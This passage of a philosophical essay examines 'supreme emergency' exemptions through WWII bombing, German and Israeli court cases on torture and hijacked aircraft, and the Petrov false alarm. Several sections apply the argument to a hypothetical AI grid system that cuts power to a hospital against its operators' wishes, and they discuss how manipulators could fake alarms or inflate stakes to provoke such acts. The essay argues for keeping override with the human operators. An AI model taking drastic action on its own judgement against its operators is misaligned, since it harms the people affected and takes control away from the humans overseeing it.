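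Britain's enemies might also want to use the plea. Bellamy points out that Serb leaders in the 1990s could have said that defeat in Bosnia and Kosovo would lead to the massacre and expulsion of Serbs. He doesn't find this very plausible, but he thinks Walzer's doctrine leaves room for the claim. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, discusses whether the idea applies neutrally to both sides. He argues that Walzer was not proposing to change the laws of war, but thinking aloud about what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that ordinary restraint is no longer workable. If Waldron is right, Walzer has created no legal permission for an enemy to claim. An enemy leader can still copy the reasoning, and one who sincerely fears the destruction of his people will find it persuasive.

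### A stricter test, or only an excuse

Primoratz wants to keep an exemption but make it much narrower. He finds at least four descriptions of the danger in Walzer's writing, ranging from a threat to morality itself down to a threat to one community's "survival and freedom". The last could mean no more than a state's loss of independence, which would hardly justify a massacre. Nathanson had raised a similar worry in 2006. He wrote that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans would have thought "supreme emergency" an apt description of their situation, and that Osama bin Laden's supporters probably saw Western culture as an ultimate threat to everything decent in their lives.

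Primoratz proposes replacing "supreme emergency" with "moral disaster", which covers only the extermination of a people or its violent expulsion from its land. He leaves out enslavement because enslaved people can still hope for freedom. He also requires very strong reasons to believe that killing civilians will prevent the disaster and that nothing else will. Walzer allows a leader to wager because certainty is impossible. Primoratz replies that the leader is wagering with other people's lives and must not kill them without such strong reasons, even if the situation is desperate.

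Primoratz calls the bombing campaign an unmitigated atrocity. Nobody had strong evidence that burning German cities would save the Jews of Europe, though the Nazis' attempt to exterminate them might seem to be a danger that passes even his narrower test.

Nathanson would rather have no exemption at all, because leaders will misuse any that exists. Primoratz has a good reply. If a people on the verge of extermination were told to accept it because others might later follow their example and break the rule with less reason, they could fairly ask why they should die to prevent someone else's misconduct.

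Brian Orend thinks that bombing civilians in a supreme emergency is wrong but may be excusable. He compares it to a man who grabs a bystander as a shield against a murderer. We might excuse the man if he acted from sheer terror, without saying that he did the right thing. Orend believes that a country facing destruction will behave the same way, so its leaders have an excuse but no justification. This view avoids the puzzle of an act that is both right and wrong, but it doesn't fit the history very well. Primoratz points out that British leaders debated the bombing in committees, compared options and kept detailed records, and that a minister who behaved like a terrified animal would have had to leave the room. Orend's excuse also couldn't serve as a policy, because people can't plan to be too frightened to think.

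### Anscombe and Nagel on killing the innocent

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe rejected every version of the exemption. In 1956 she opposed Oxford University's decision to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, the US president who had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Her pamphlet *Mr Truman's Degree* argues that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder. She accepted that an attack on a military target may kill civilians nearby, but in area bombing civilian deaths were part of the plan, because the raids were supposed to break German morale. She also thought the Allies' demand for unconditional surrender had done much to create the supposed necessity of choosing between invading Japan and using the atomic bomb.

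In *War and Massacre*, Thomas Nagel tried to explain the reason for the prohibition. As Schwenkenbecher quotes him, hostile treatment of a person must be justified by "something about that person". A soldier who shoots at an enemy soldier is responding to a threat that the enemy soldier poses. A bomber crew that burns a street to put pressure on a government is using the residents to influence someone else, and can't point to anything about them that would explain to them why they should die.

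Nagel was less sure than Anscombe that absolutism settles every case. He thought that a person might face a situation in which every course leaves him guilty. Walzer agreed about the guilt, but he again appealed to the duties of office. Leaders may sacrifice themselves for a moral rule, he said, but not their fellow citizens. An absolutist can reply that German children had never entrusted their lives to Churchill, and that a duty to protect some people doesn't create a right to kill others.

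Bellamy tries to show that a country can accept an absolute ban on deliberate attacks on civilians and still defend itself. In a supreme emergency, he allows a great deal of unintended harm. Pilots may fly higher for safety, although their bombs will then be less accurate, and commanders may send more aircraft to compensate. He would even allow small nuclear weapons against concentrations of troops. He expects fewer civilians would die under this rule than under Walzer's, but concedes that he can't prove it.

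Anscombe would have distrusted some of this, since she mocked the idea that a bomber could make killing innocent just by directing his intention elsewhere. Butt's figures also make the distinction hard to apply in 1941. Walzer thinks it would have been dishonest to name a factory as the target when the crews would probably miss it and hit the houses around it. Anyone who took the absolute ban seriously would have had to keep the bombers away from German cities at night, or at least until the crews could aim accurately.

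### What the raids could be expected to achieve

A simplified sum helps to separate the uncertainties. Let *p* be the chance of a Nazi victory without the city raids and *q* the chance with them. If a Nazi victory would cost *D* lives and the raids cost *C*, the raids save lives on balance only when

(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *C*.

If a German victory would have killed 10 million more people (an invented figure) and the raids killed 300,000, the raids had to lower the chance of that victory by more than three percentage points. A short campaign that killed 10,000 had to lower it by just over a tenth of a point. A consequentialist could therefore approve the early raids on fairly weak evidence. But if the raids did not affect who won, no value of *D*, however large, could justify them.

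Walzer tests whether a danger is close, which means a high *p*, and whether it is horrifying, which means a high *D*. Neither test covers whether bombing would make *q* lower than *p*. Walzer does tell the leader to look for alternatives, but he asks readers to suppose that the raids would make a large difference. Primoratz addresses this gap by demanding strong evidence.

In 1940 it was reasonable to put *p* high. But Bellamy argues that Britain escaped the immediate danger because the German air force failed to win control of the skies over Britain, and bombing German cities had little to do with that. He adds that firepower used against a city can't also be used against the enemy's army. If the raids took aircraft away from Britain's defence, they could even have made defeat more likely.

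The evidence that terror would break German morale was also poor. According to War on the Rocks, planners ignored the apparent rise in British morale under German bombing. Bellamy reports that German production in July 1944 was more than three times its February 1942 level, though it might have grown faster without the raids. Some historians also credit the bombing with tying down guns and fighter aircraft that the German army needed at the front. But most of that benefit came after 1942, when, on Walzer's account, the emergency was over.

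Britain had alternatives, though none promised a quick victory. One was to use bombers to support troops and ships, as commanders kept asking. Walzer accepts that Britain could also have postponed its air offensive until conditions improved, and that the rules of war would have required this. Bellamy notes that Hugh Trenchard, the first head of the Royal Air Force, said in the 1920s that the army's policy was to defeat the enemy's army while "ours is to defeat the enemy nation". In the early 1930s another officer, John Slessor, lectured on using aircraft to cut supply lines and support troops. The air force mostly followed Trenchard, and by 1940 it had little else to offer ministers who wanted to attack Germany.

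Bellamy concludes that the air force partly created the terrible choice of 1940. A prime minister still has to use the aircraft and crews he already has, but this history means that the people who spent 20 years of peace planning for attacks on civilians share the blame with those who ordered them in a crisis.

On this evidence the early raids are harder to defend than Walzer allows, especially after August 1941, when the government had Butt's figures. He has a good argument that a leader may kill civilians if doing so gives a real chance of stopping something like a Nazi victory, but he hasn't shown that the bombing gave Britain that chance.

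### Declaring the emergency and ending it

In 1939 Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, used the phrase "supreme emergency" to argue for laying mines in neutral Norway's waters to stop ships carrying Swedish iron ore to Germany. Walzer thinks there was no emergency at the time, since the Allied armies had not fought a battle, and that Churchill was hoping for a quick victory. The navy laid the mines on 8 April 1940. Germany, which had been tracking the British plans for months, invaded Norway the next day and kept its ore supply for the rest of the war. Churchill had already declared one supreme emergency too early when a real one came a few months later.

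It is also unclear when the real emergency ended. Walzer writes of danger lasting until the summer of 1942, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes him to mean roughly the end of 1941 and notes that he gives no date. Philosophers with decades of hindsight differ by half a year, so a government at war could easily have been wrong by more.

Churchill recognized the change, described it accurately in July 1942, and continued the bombing. By then Bomber Command had aircraft, crews and a commander who resisted every attempt to use them for anything else. The public was in no position to object because, according to opinion surveys, a large majority still believed in 1944 that the raids were directed only at military targets. Churchill did not suggest reviewing the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror" until after Dresden. The strategic air offensive ended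 in mid-April 1945, about three weeks before Germany surrendered.

Walzer wanted leaders with dirty hands to admit their guilt, and Churchill never did. Instead his government withheld honours. Harris, unlike other well-known commanders, received no peerage, and the bomber crews had no plaque in Westminster Abbey like the one for fighter pilots. Walzer thinks this was better than nothing, although it was unfair to men who had done what their leaders asked. He would have preferred Churchill to praise the crews' courage and tell the country plainly about the harm done to secure its survival.

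Any agent that claims such an exemption, including a machine, judges its own emergency. Butt could correct the bomber crews because he had evidence that didn't depend on their word. The grid system from the opening example would act on its own forecast within ten minutes, probably before anyone could check it. The exemption would also be a standing rule. Waldron may be right that Walzer was only thinking aloud, but engineers who train a system to make exceptions give it a rule that it will apply whenever it believes the conditions hold.

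The second is that an exception can outlast the reasons for it. Legislatures often put an expiry date on emergency powers so that the officials who use them don't also decide when they end. After cutting off the hospital, a grid system might keep forecasting a blackout for hours because of the same faulty sensor, and leave the power off all that time. Its designers could at least let the operators reconnect the district at any time, whatever the forecast, though that might be too late for some of the 20 patients.

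## Two German cases: a threat of torture in 2002 and a law on hijacked aircraft

No court ever tried Churchill or Harris for the raids on German cities. German courts have since ruled on two smaller cases in which the state wanted to break a basic prohibition to save lives. In 2004 they convicted a police officer who had already broken such a prohibition, but hardly punished him. In 2006 they ruled that parliament could not authorize a breach in advance.

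### The threat in the Frankfurt police station

The judgment of the European Court of Human Rights in *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010) sets out the facts. On 27 September 2002 Magnus Gäfgen, a law student, lured an eleven-year-old boy, the son of a banking family, into his flat and suffocated him. He hid the body under a jetty at a pond about an hour's drive from Frankfurt and demanded a million euros from the parents. Police watched him collect the ransom and arrested him on 30 September. He let the police think that the boy was alive and held by other kidnappers in a hut by a lake.

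Early the next morning Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy chief of the Frankfurt police, ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain, and to have it inflicted if the threat failed. Daschner had given such orders the evening before, but his heads of department had resisted because they wanted to keep questioning Gäfgen and to confront him with the boy's family. The officer told Gäfgen that a specialist was on his way by helicopter and would hurt him without leaving traces. A police doctor had agreed to supervise. After about ten minutes Gäfgen said where the boy was.

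This is about as close as a real case has come to the ticking bomb scenario. The police had the right man, and the threat made him tell the truth quickly. But the boy had been dead for four days, so the threat saved nobody. Daschner knew this was possible, and wrote in a note for the police file that day that the boy was in great danger "if he was still alive at all". He probably hadn't run out of alternatives either, since his senior staff were proposing some.

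### A conviction with almost no penalty

The Frankfurt Regional Court convicted both men in December 2004, the officer of coercion and Daschner of inciting him to it. It rejected their plea of necessity because the threat violated human dignity, which German law protects without exceptions or balancing. It fined the officer 3,600 euros and Daschner 10,800 but suspended both fines, so each man would pay only if he offended again.

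The court gave many reasons for this leniency. The two men had wanted only to save the child, they were exhausted and under great pressure, and Daschner had made a record that same day of what he did. The court held against Daschner that he had not acted on impulse and had put Gäfgen's murder conviction at risk. It thought the guilty verdict was enough to make clear that such orders are illegal.

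Daschner's sentence only partly fits Walzer's idea of dirty hands, in which a politician does what he ought to do and is still guilty of it. The Frankfurt judges said they understood why Daschner gave the order, but they never said he ought to have given it.

Gäfgen, by then serving a life sentence, complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which held that the threat was inhuman treatment but not cruel enough to count as torture. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids both absolutely, even during a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation", so Walzer's supreme emergency would be no excuse. The judges accepted that the officers had acted to save a child but held that this motive did not affect whether the threat was lawful.

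They also criticised the fines as "almost token" and "manifestly disproportionate", and thought such a sentence would not deter the police in the next difficult case. Daschner's later appointment as head of another police authority gave them "serious doubts" that Germany had taken the matter seriously. Gäfgen's claim for compensation had also made no real progress in more than three years. He lost his other complaint, that his murder trial was unfair, because the German court had excluded everything he said before the trial and he had then confessed again in the courtroom.

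ECHR Blog's *Gäfgen Grand Chamber Judgment* (2010) reports that the judges divided eleven to six on both questions. The six who dissented over the ill-treatment saw little point in the ruling. In their opinion, which the legal database Lexploria carries, they point out that the German courts had already admitted the violation and that Gäfgen would not even receive any money from the case. (A Frankfurt court awarded him 3,000 euros in 2011.)

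The majority had the better argument, because other police officers can see how lightly an offender was punished as well as whether he was convicted. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen argued in 1984 that criminal law contains rules for the public about how to behave and rules for judges about how to treat people who misbehave. Judges can be merciful without weakening the law only as long as the public doesn't hear about the mercy. The press followed the Daschner trial closely, so a German officer who faces the same choice today knows that the likely consequences are a fine he won't have to pay and a move to another department.

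### The law on hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man seized a small plane, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he could make a phone call to the United States. The police evacuated the city centre. After half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He made the call, landed and gave himself up.

In response to this scare and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed an Aviation Security Act, which became law in January 2005. Under section 14(3), the defence minister could order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Pilots first had to try to warn and divert the aircraft, force it to land or fire warning shots.

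Six people complained that the state could now deliberately kill them as the victims of a crime. They said the law affected them because they flew often. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* and declared the provision void.

Its main argument was that the state may not treat a person as a mere object. Passengers on a hijacked plane are helpless, and the hijackers are already using them as things. A government that shoots the plane down does the same, the judges held, because it kills the passengers "as a means to save others" and decides alone whether they will live. They then went through the usual defences of such an order:

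- **Consent.** Some argued that anyone who boards a plane accepts the risk of being shot down. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- **The passengers will die anyway.** Human dignity doesn't depend on how long someone has left to live, and in practice nobody can be sure that they will die.
- **A duty to sacrifice oneself for the community.** The court left open whether such a duty exists. If it does, it would apply only to attacks meant to destroy the state and its legal order, which a hijacking is not.
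- **The people on the ground.** The state must protect them too, but only by means the constitution allows.

Although this court is as close to absolutism as any, its reply about sacrifice leaves room for a narrow exception in something like a supreme emergency. It did not say what it would decide if the whole legal order were about to collapse.

The judges also asked what a minister would know. The pilots' association told them that fighter pilots can get only so close to a suspicious plane, and that the hijackers' intentions remain speculation to the end. The cabin crews' union said that news would have to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground while the situation changed within seconds. So the minister would usually be acting on suspicion.

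The judges had no objection in principle to shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. Doing so treats the attackers as responsible for what they have chosen to do, and if the suspicion is wrong, those on board can show it by turning away. The judges still struck down this part of the provision, because the constitution did not then let the federal government use military weapons in a domestic disaster.

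### Whether the court was right about dignity

The most damaging criticism of the judgment is that shooting down the plane doesn't use the passengers as a means. The fighter pilot needs to bring down the aircraft, and he would save just as many people on the ground if it carried no passengers, so the passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the rescue. Daschner's threat was different, because it could work only through Gäfgen's fear. The ban on using people as objects therefore fits his threat well but is hard to apply to shooting down the plane. By the same test, the grid system in the opening example would not be using the 20 hospital patients either.

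The critic can add that the people in the target building also have dignity and are just as helpless. If the passengers will die within minutes anyway, the court's rule protects those minutes by leaving everyone on the ground to die.

The court's point about uncertainty stands up better, though a consequentialist won't think it decisive. Suppose a plane carries *N* innocent people and would kill *G* more on the ground, and the chance that it really is a weapon is *p*. Shooting it down kills *N* people, if the wreckage hits nobody. Holding fire kills *p* × (*N* + *G*) on average. Shooting therefore costs fewer lives whenever

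*p* > *N* / (*N* + *G*).

In Ferdinand von Schirach's play *Terror*, a plane with 164 people on board is heading for a stadium that holds 70,000. If a minister compared only expected deaths, a chance of about one in 430 that the plane would hit the stadium would be enough to justify shooting it down. A minister who followed this rule would shoot down many airliners that had only lost radio contact. The usual claim that the passengers will die anyway is true only if the plane is really going to crash, and the minister would fire even when the probability of that was tiny.

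This is a better reason for the ruling than the one about objects. Parliament had to write a single rule for every suspicious aircraft, and ministers would have applied it in a hurry to cases like the confused man over Frankfurt. But it doesn't justify an absolute ban, because a stricter statute could have required near certainty. The judges would have struck down that statute too.

They also said they did not need to decide how criminal law should treat someone who shot a plane down anyway. In 2007 the defence minister, Franz Josef Jung, announced that he would give the order in an extreme case despite the judgment, and an association of fighter pilots advised its members to refuse. In von Schirach's play, a pilot shoots down a plane against orders and stands trial for murder, and the audience gives the verdict. When German television broadcast the play in 2016, about 87 per cent of the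 viewers who voted acquitted him.

### Permission beforehand or judgement afterwards

So German law forbids these acts in advance but allows leniency afterwards. In the years after 2001, two lawyers based in the United States drew opposite lessons from this kind of arrangement.

Alan Dershowitz thought that governments facing a real ticking bomb would torture the suspect whatever the law said. He said he opposed torture, but if it was going to happen, he wanted an official to ask a judge for a warrant first. The judge would demand evidence, there would be a record, and somebody would have to take responsibility. He expected this system to lead to less torture than one where agents torture in secret and politicians ignore it.

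The proposal's weakness is that the judge would hear only from the officers and would have minutes to decide. The American court that approves secret surveillance refused only a handful of more than 18,000 applications between 1979 and 2004. A judge would also find it harder to refuse an officer who says that a child is dying. Daschner would probably have got his warrant, even though the boy was already dead.

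Oren Gross agreed with Dershowitz that officials will sometimes break the ban, but wanted the law to stay absolute. Under his proposal, an official who believes only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe may commit it, provided he admits it openly. The public then judges him. It may send him to prison or vote him out, or it may forgive him through a jury, a pardon or an act of parliament. Gross relies on the official's uncertainty about how the public will judge him to make him hesitate. Lincoln did something similar in 1861, when he enlarged the army without authority and later asked Congress for approval, which it gave.

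Daschner's note for the file is the kind of openness Gross had in mind, though one kidnapping is hardly a national catastrophe. His case also shows a weakness in Gross's scheme. Many Germans sympathised with him, and few with the man he threatened. The television vote suggests that a public which hears about the people saved will acquit by a large majority, in which case officials would have little doubt that the public would excuse them. The scheme also depends on a confession from the person with the most to lose by it, and people who torture in secret don't usually keep a record that would expose them.

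### The Israeli ruling and what followed

Israel tried a third arrangement. Internal directives let its security service's interrogators shake suspects violently, or tie them to a low, tilted chair for hours with a sack over the head, when this seemed immediately necessary to save lives. The government argued that these methods were lawful because Israeli criminal law has a necessity defence, which excuses a person who commits an offence to prevent serious harm when there is no alternative.

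The Supreme Court of Israel rejected this argument in *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel* (1999). It accepted that an interrogator on trial might be able to plead necessity in a ticking-bomb case. But the defence covers someone improvising in an unforeseen emergency, whereas a directive is a plan made in advance. So although the defence may save an individual interrogator from prison, it can't authorise a whole service to use force. Only parliament could do that, by passing a law that met constitutional limits. One judge, Yaakov Kedmi, agreed with the result but wanted to suspend the ruling for a year, so that the state would not be helpless if a ticking-bomb case arose during that time.

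The ruling also let the attorney general set his own guidelines on when he would not prosecute interrogators who had acted from necessity. The guidelines, issued within two months, said that he could not permit force in advance but could say in advance what kinds of act he might excuse, and that interrogators deserved "an appropriate measure of legal certainty". The security service then wrote its own rules on how interrogators should consult their superiors during an interrogation.

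Firas Tbeish challenged these rules after interrogators used what the state calls "special means" on him in September 2012. They suspected he knew about a hidden store of weapons and a planned attack. He said they beat him, bent him backwards over a chair and shook him until he passed out. They denied most of this, and officials closed his complaint without a criminal investigation. In *Tbeish v. Attorney General* (2018), the Supreme Court of Israel upheld that decision. After hearing in closed session what the special means were, the judges found that he had not proved torture and that necessity covered the interrogators' actions. He had led the interrogators to a large number of weapons, and another member of his network had admitted planning a kidnapping.

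Nobody knew when the attack was planned for, and Justice Amit said that this was not "a classic 'ticking bomb'". The 1999 ruling had already allowed for a danger some weeks away, so part of this breadth dated from then. But that ruling was about an improvised reaction, and by 2018 interrogators worked under written rules, could call senior officers and had a good idea of what the attorney general would excuse.

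The judges answered that an interrogator sees only part of the intelligence, and that a senior officer is more likely to restrain him than to urge him on. The state added that it had relied on necessity in only a "tiny percentage" of terrorism interrogations. Outsiders can't check this claim because the methods are secret. According to a 2026 statement published by OHCHR, the UN's human rights office, 1,680 complaints against Israel's intelligence services had not led to one indictment. Many of those complaints may be unfounded, but if prosecutors never charge anyone, an interrogator has no more reason to hesitate than he would with a permit. The UN Committee against Torture raised the same worry in November 2025, according to Scoop's *UN Committee Against Torture Publishes Findings On Albania, Argentina, Bahrain And Israel*, and asked Israel to say what the special means are.

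### Whether emergency powers spread

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) repeats the philosopher Giorgio Agamben's warning that emergency powers tend to become normal and to grow. The Israeli case and others give it some support. In 1974, after bombs in Birmingham pubs, the British parliament passed a terrorism act with "Temporary Provisions" in its title. It kept renewing or replacing the act until a permanent law took over in 2000 and 2001. An article of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president rule by decree when public order was in danger. In 1932 such decrees outnumbered ordinary laws by more than ten to one, and in 1933 Hitler's government used the same article to suspend basic rights.

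The Roman dictatorship is the best evidence on the other side. From about 500 to 202 BC, the Romans repeatedly gave one man command over the state in a crisis. A consul named him, usually on the senate's advice and for a particular task, and he had to give up the office within six months. Cincinnatus is supposed to have won his war and gone home after about two weeks. No dictator in those three centuries kept the power. Sulla and Caesar revived the title in the first century BC and dropped the time limit, but they had armies behind them, and the office had been out of use for 120 years. That looks more like seizing power under an old name than gradually widening an exception.

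Rome did have an exception that grew through leniency. In 121 BC the senate urged the consul Lucius Opimius to see that the state came to no harm, and he had many of his political opponents killed without trial. A court tried and acquitted him the next year, and later consuls took this as a precedent. In 63 BC Cicero relied on a similar decree to execute five conspirators without trial, and a few years later his enemies drove him into exile for it.

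Exceptions, then, do not always spread. The dictatorship stayed within its limits as long as it ended on a fixed date, regardless of what the dictator thought of the danger. The British act also needed renewal, but the people who wanted the power decided whether to renew it. The story of Opimius suggests that forgiving one official can weaken a rule as much as rewriting it.

### What carries over to a machine

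Designers can copy the German prohibition by training a system, before they deploy it, never to cut power to a hospital without authorisation. Training is imperfect, as was the ban, which Daschner broke.

Mercy is much harder to copy. Rost uses a standard account of accountability, in which an institution must be open about what it does, answer to somebody for it and face consequences. The grid system could do some of this, because it can keep complete logs and engineers can ask it for its reasons, although its explanation may not match what actually produced the decision. But it is unclear whether anything would count as a penalty for software, and there is no single system to put on trial, because the same trained disposition may be running in a hundred cities.

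Suppose one copy cuts off a hospital against its operators' wishes, and its forecast proves right. After an inquiry, the company decides, as the Frankfurt court did, to condemn the act but be lenient with the one who did it. The Frankfurt sentence applied to one man, and every other officer still had his own conscience and career to consider. The company, however, can't forgive one copy without also setting a rule for the others. If it leaves the software alone, every other copy will do the same thing whenever its forecast looks similar, so the company has in effect authorized such acts in advance, as the 2005 aviation law did. If it retrains the software, it has brought back the ban. It could also write a narrower exception, but that would be another rule made in advance.

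The Israeli judges' reasoning supports the same conclusion. They quoted two legal scholars who thought necessity was a poor way to regulate situations "the circumstances of which are known and may repeat themselves". An engineer who decides what a system should do in an emergency has already foreseen that emergency. Unlike Daschner, she can't plead that she was exhausted and under extreme pressure. She is setting a rule for cases that haven't happened yet, as parliament was when it drafted section 14(3).

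The operators on shift are in Daschner's position. One of them can look at the system's forecast, decide that the night is an exception, cut off the district by hand and write a note for the file. A court can then judge that person, harshly or gently, without changing what happens in the other cities. For this to work, the system must show the operators its evidence quickly, and the switch must be within their reach. Even then, 2,000 people die if the forecast is right and nobody on shift is willing to act on it.

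## The Soviet false missile alarm of 1983 and trust in one's own judgement

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had to decide whether to believe a computer warning that a nuclear war was starting. He was in charge of the duty team at Serpukhov-15, a secret Soviet command centre south of Moscow, where computers analysed data from satellites that watched American missile fields for the heat of a launch. Petrov correctly decided that the warning was false. People often cite him to show that a human should be able to overrule a machine. The incident also raises the harder question of how far any agent should trust its own conclusion that a catastrophe is coming.

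### What Petrov saw and did

A siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. It soon reported four more missiles, and the message changed to "missile strike". BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on an interview with Petrov, describes his clear orders to register any launch, report it to the military and political leadership, and go by the computer readouts. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting, but he knew that every second he took left the leaders less time.

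It was a tense month. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. According to a study of nuclear near misses by the research institute Chatham House, Soviet controllers were tracking an American surveillance plane, lost it when the two aircraft crossed on radar, and followed the airliner instead. The fighter pilot reported flashing lights, but no one on the ground reconsidered.

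Several things struck Petrov as wrong. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American attack, but the computer showed five. Radar operators told him they had detected none, though Physics Today notes that ground radar would not have picked up real missiles until minutes later. The satellites were new and unreliable. Historians count 12 satellite failures before that night, according to Chatham House, and Petrov had just spent weeks debugging the main computer. Even the strength of the alert made him suspicious, because a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks and he doubted that anything could pass them all so cleanly. RFE/RL also quotes him as saying he had "a funny feeling" in his gut.

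He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters, reported a malfunction and waited. After 23 minutes nothing had exploded.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) identified the probable cause. During the alarm, the satellite, a missile base in Montana and the sun lay on a straight line. Sunlight reflected off high clouds above the base into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it looked like the hot gas of a rocket. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But clouds at that height lie above much of the air, and near the equinox they reflected sunlight towards the satellite. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using an extra satellite that viewed the same missile fields from a different angle.

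### Where the accounts differ

The BBC article says both that Petrov decided not to report the alarm to his superiors and that he called headquarters to report a malfunction. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". These accounts are consistent if he declined to confirm an attack and reported a malfunction instead, as Chatham House describes. Petrov may not have been the General Staff's only source of warning. Forden and colleagues think the warnings possibly went to it automatically, because Petrov's account suggests that its officers were calling him for more information.

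Whether he disobeyed depends on what his job was. The BBC calls his decision a breach of his instructions. But Forden and colleagues say his centre was supposed to validate satellite warnings before passing them on. If so, he was surely allowed to reject one. His superiors praised him at first but later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for the system's flaws.

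The largest disagreement is over whether Petrov prevented a war. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated if their officers had told them they were under attack. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes Pavel Podvig, one of Forden's co-authors, who disagrees. He says that several higher command centres would have examined the alert, and that the leaders would have fired only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Before that, he says, they would at most have issued a preliminary command that made it possible to transmit a launch order later.

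Podvig has the better evidence about procedure. But frightened people may not follow it, and the loss of the airliner had just shown how badly a rushed identification could go. Petrov could not know how his superiors would react, so he deserves credit for his decision whichever expert is right.

### How likely an attack was after the alarm

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much such an alarm should count. It combines how probable something was beforehand with how often the new evidence turns up when that thing is true and when it is false. The numbers here are purely illustrative. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 95 per cent of attacks, and it raises a false alarm on 1 quiet night in 1,000. Ten million nights would look roughly like this:

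| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No attack | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |

Only 95 of the 10,095 alarms are genuine. As a formula,

P(attack | alarm) = (0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0094,

or just under 1 per cent. The alarm makes an attack more than 900 times as likely as before, and it is still almost certainly false, because attacks are so much rarer than faults.

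Petrov later put the odds at 50-50. To reach that figure from the first alarm alone, with the same detector, he would have had to start from a chance of about 1 in 950 that the United States would attack that day. That means expecting an American attack about every two and a half years, which is pessimistic even for 1983.

The four later launch reports should have added little to the probability of a real attack, because sunlight in one satellite's sensors can produce five false reports as easily as one. If an independent system with the same error rates had also raised an alarm, the probability would have risen to about 90 per cent. Like the satellite's five reports, ten runs of the same forecasting model would tend to agree even when wrong, because they share the same flaws.

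The small number of missiles was much better evidence. Suppose that only 1 in 50 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would show so few. The probability of an attack then drops from 0.94 per cent to about 0.04 per cent.

### Why a 1 per cent chance can still favour acting

As with the power cut, an alarm that is almost certainly false can still favour acting. Suppose an alarm with these error rates reaches an agent that could respond with a wrongful act. The act is certain to kill 100 people, and if the danger is real, it has a 50 per cent chance of averting 100,000 deaths. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the act saves lives on average whenever

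*p* × 0.5 × 100,000 > 100,

which means whenever *p* is above 0.2 per cent. At 0.94 per cent, a reasoner that compared only expected deaths would act. Over 1,000 such alarms it would kill 100,000 people and save about 470,000. It would also, more than 99 times in 100, have killed 100 people for nothing.

Petrov's own choice was easier in this respect. Retaliating for an imaginary attack would itself have started a nuclear war. Because the response was as bad as the danger, a low probability that the attack was real was enough to rule out retaliation.

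### Alternatives, hidden harm and invented stakes

The calculation compares the wrongful act only with doing nothing. Suppose the agent could also warn people without doing any harm, and a warning had a 40 per cent chance of averting the deaths. The wrongful act would then raise that chance by only ten percentage points, and the break-even probability would rise from 0.2 to 1 per cent. At 0.94 per cent, the same reasoner would now send only the warning. Including such alternatives is probably the most useful correction in practice, since someone set on a drastic step easily overlooks more ordinary ones. It helps less with the grid system from the opening example, which has already warned its operators and has ten minutes left.

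The figure of 100 deaths may also be too low. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the act has an unforeseen effect that kills 100,000 people. That adds 1,000 expected deaths to the original 100 and raises the break-even probability to 2.2 per cent. An agent that has already decided an act is necessary is badly placed to notice such effects.

Invented stakes are the most serious problem for an AI that strangers can message. The break-even probability falls as the claimed number of deaths rises. A manipulator who wants the 100 people dead can say that ten million lives are at risk instead of 100,000, and the agent then needs to give the story only a 1 in 50,000 chance of being true. Philosophers call a version of this Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger gets your wallet by promising an absurdly large reward. An agent should find a claim less believable as its stakes go up,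 because enormous disasters are rare and liars tend to exaggerate. If belief falls at least as fast as the stakes rise, the manipulator gains nothing by exaggerating, but it is hard to be sure that a given system's probabilities behave that way.

A policy of acting on alarms also encourages people to fake them, as in the grid example. If there were four planted alarms for every accidental one in the table above, the chance that an alarm is genuine would drop to 0.19 per cent, just below the break-even point. A related argument on LessWrong, a website about reasoning well, is that murderers confess to priests only because priests keep confessions secret. A priest might think he could do good by reporting one murderer, but if priests were known to do this, murderers would soon stop confessing. Similarly, if a machine were known never to kill anyone in response to an alarm, few people would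 bother to fake one.

### Keeping a rule against one's own reasoning

A careful reasoner could improve its calculation by including all of these corrections, but that will not help much if the reasoner itself is faulty. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed this problem in two blog posts.

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky notes that people who seize power often believe they are doing it for everyone's good and then use it for themselves. He suggests that we evolved this pattern because it served our ancestors well. If so, feeling that you would help the tribe by taking power is poor evidence that you would. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware". He proposes a rule that you should not cheat to gain power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. The rule needs that last condition, absurd as it sounds, because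 otherwise everyone would claim to be the exception, since a corrupted judgement feels like a plain fact to the person who makes it. Yudkowsky still considers this consequentialism, because the results are awful when humans decide each case on its merits.

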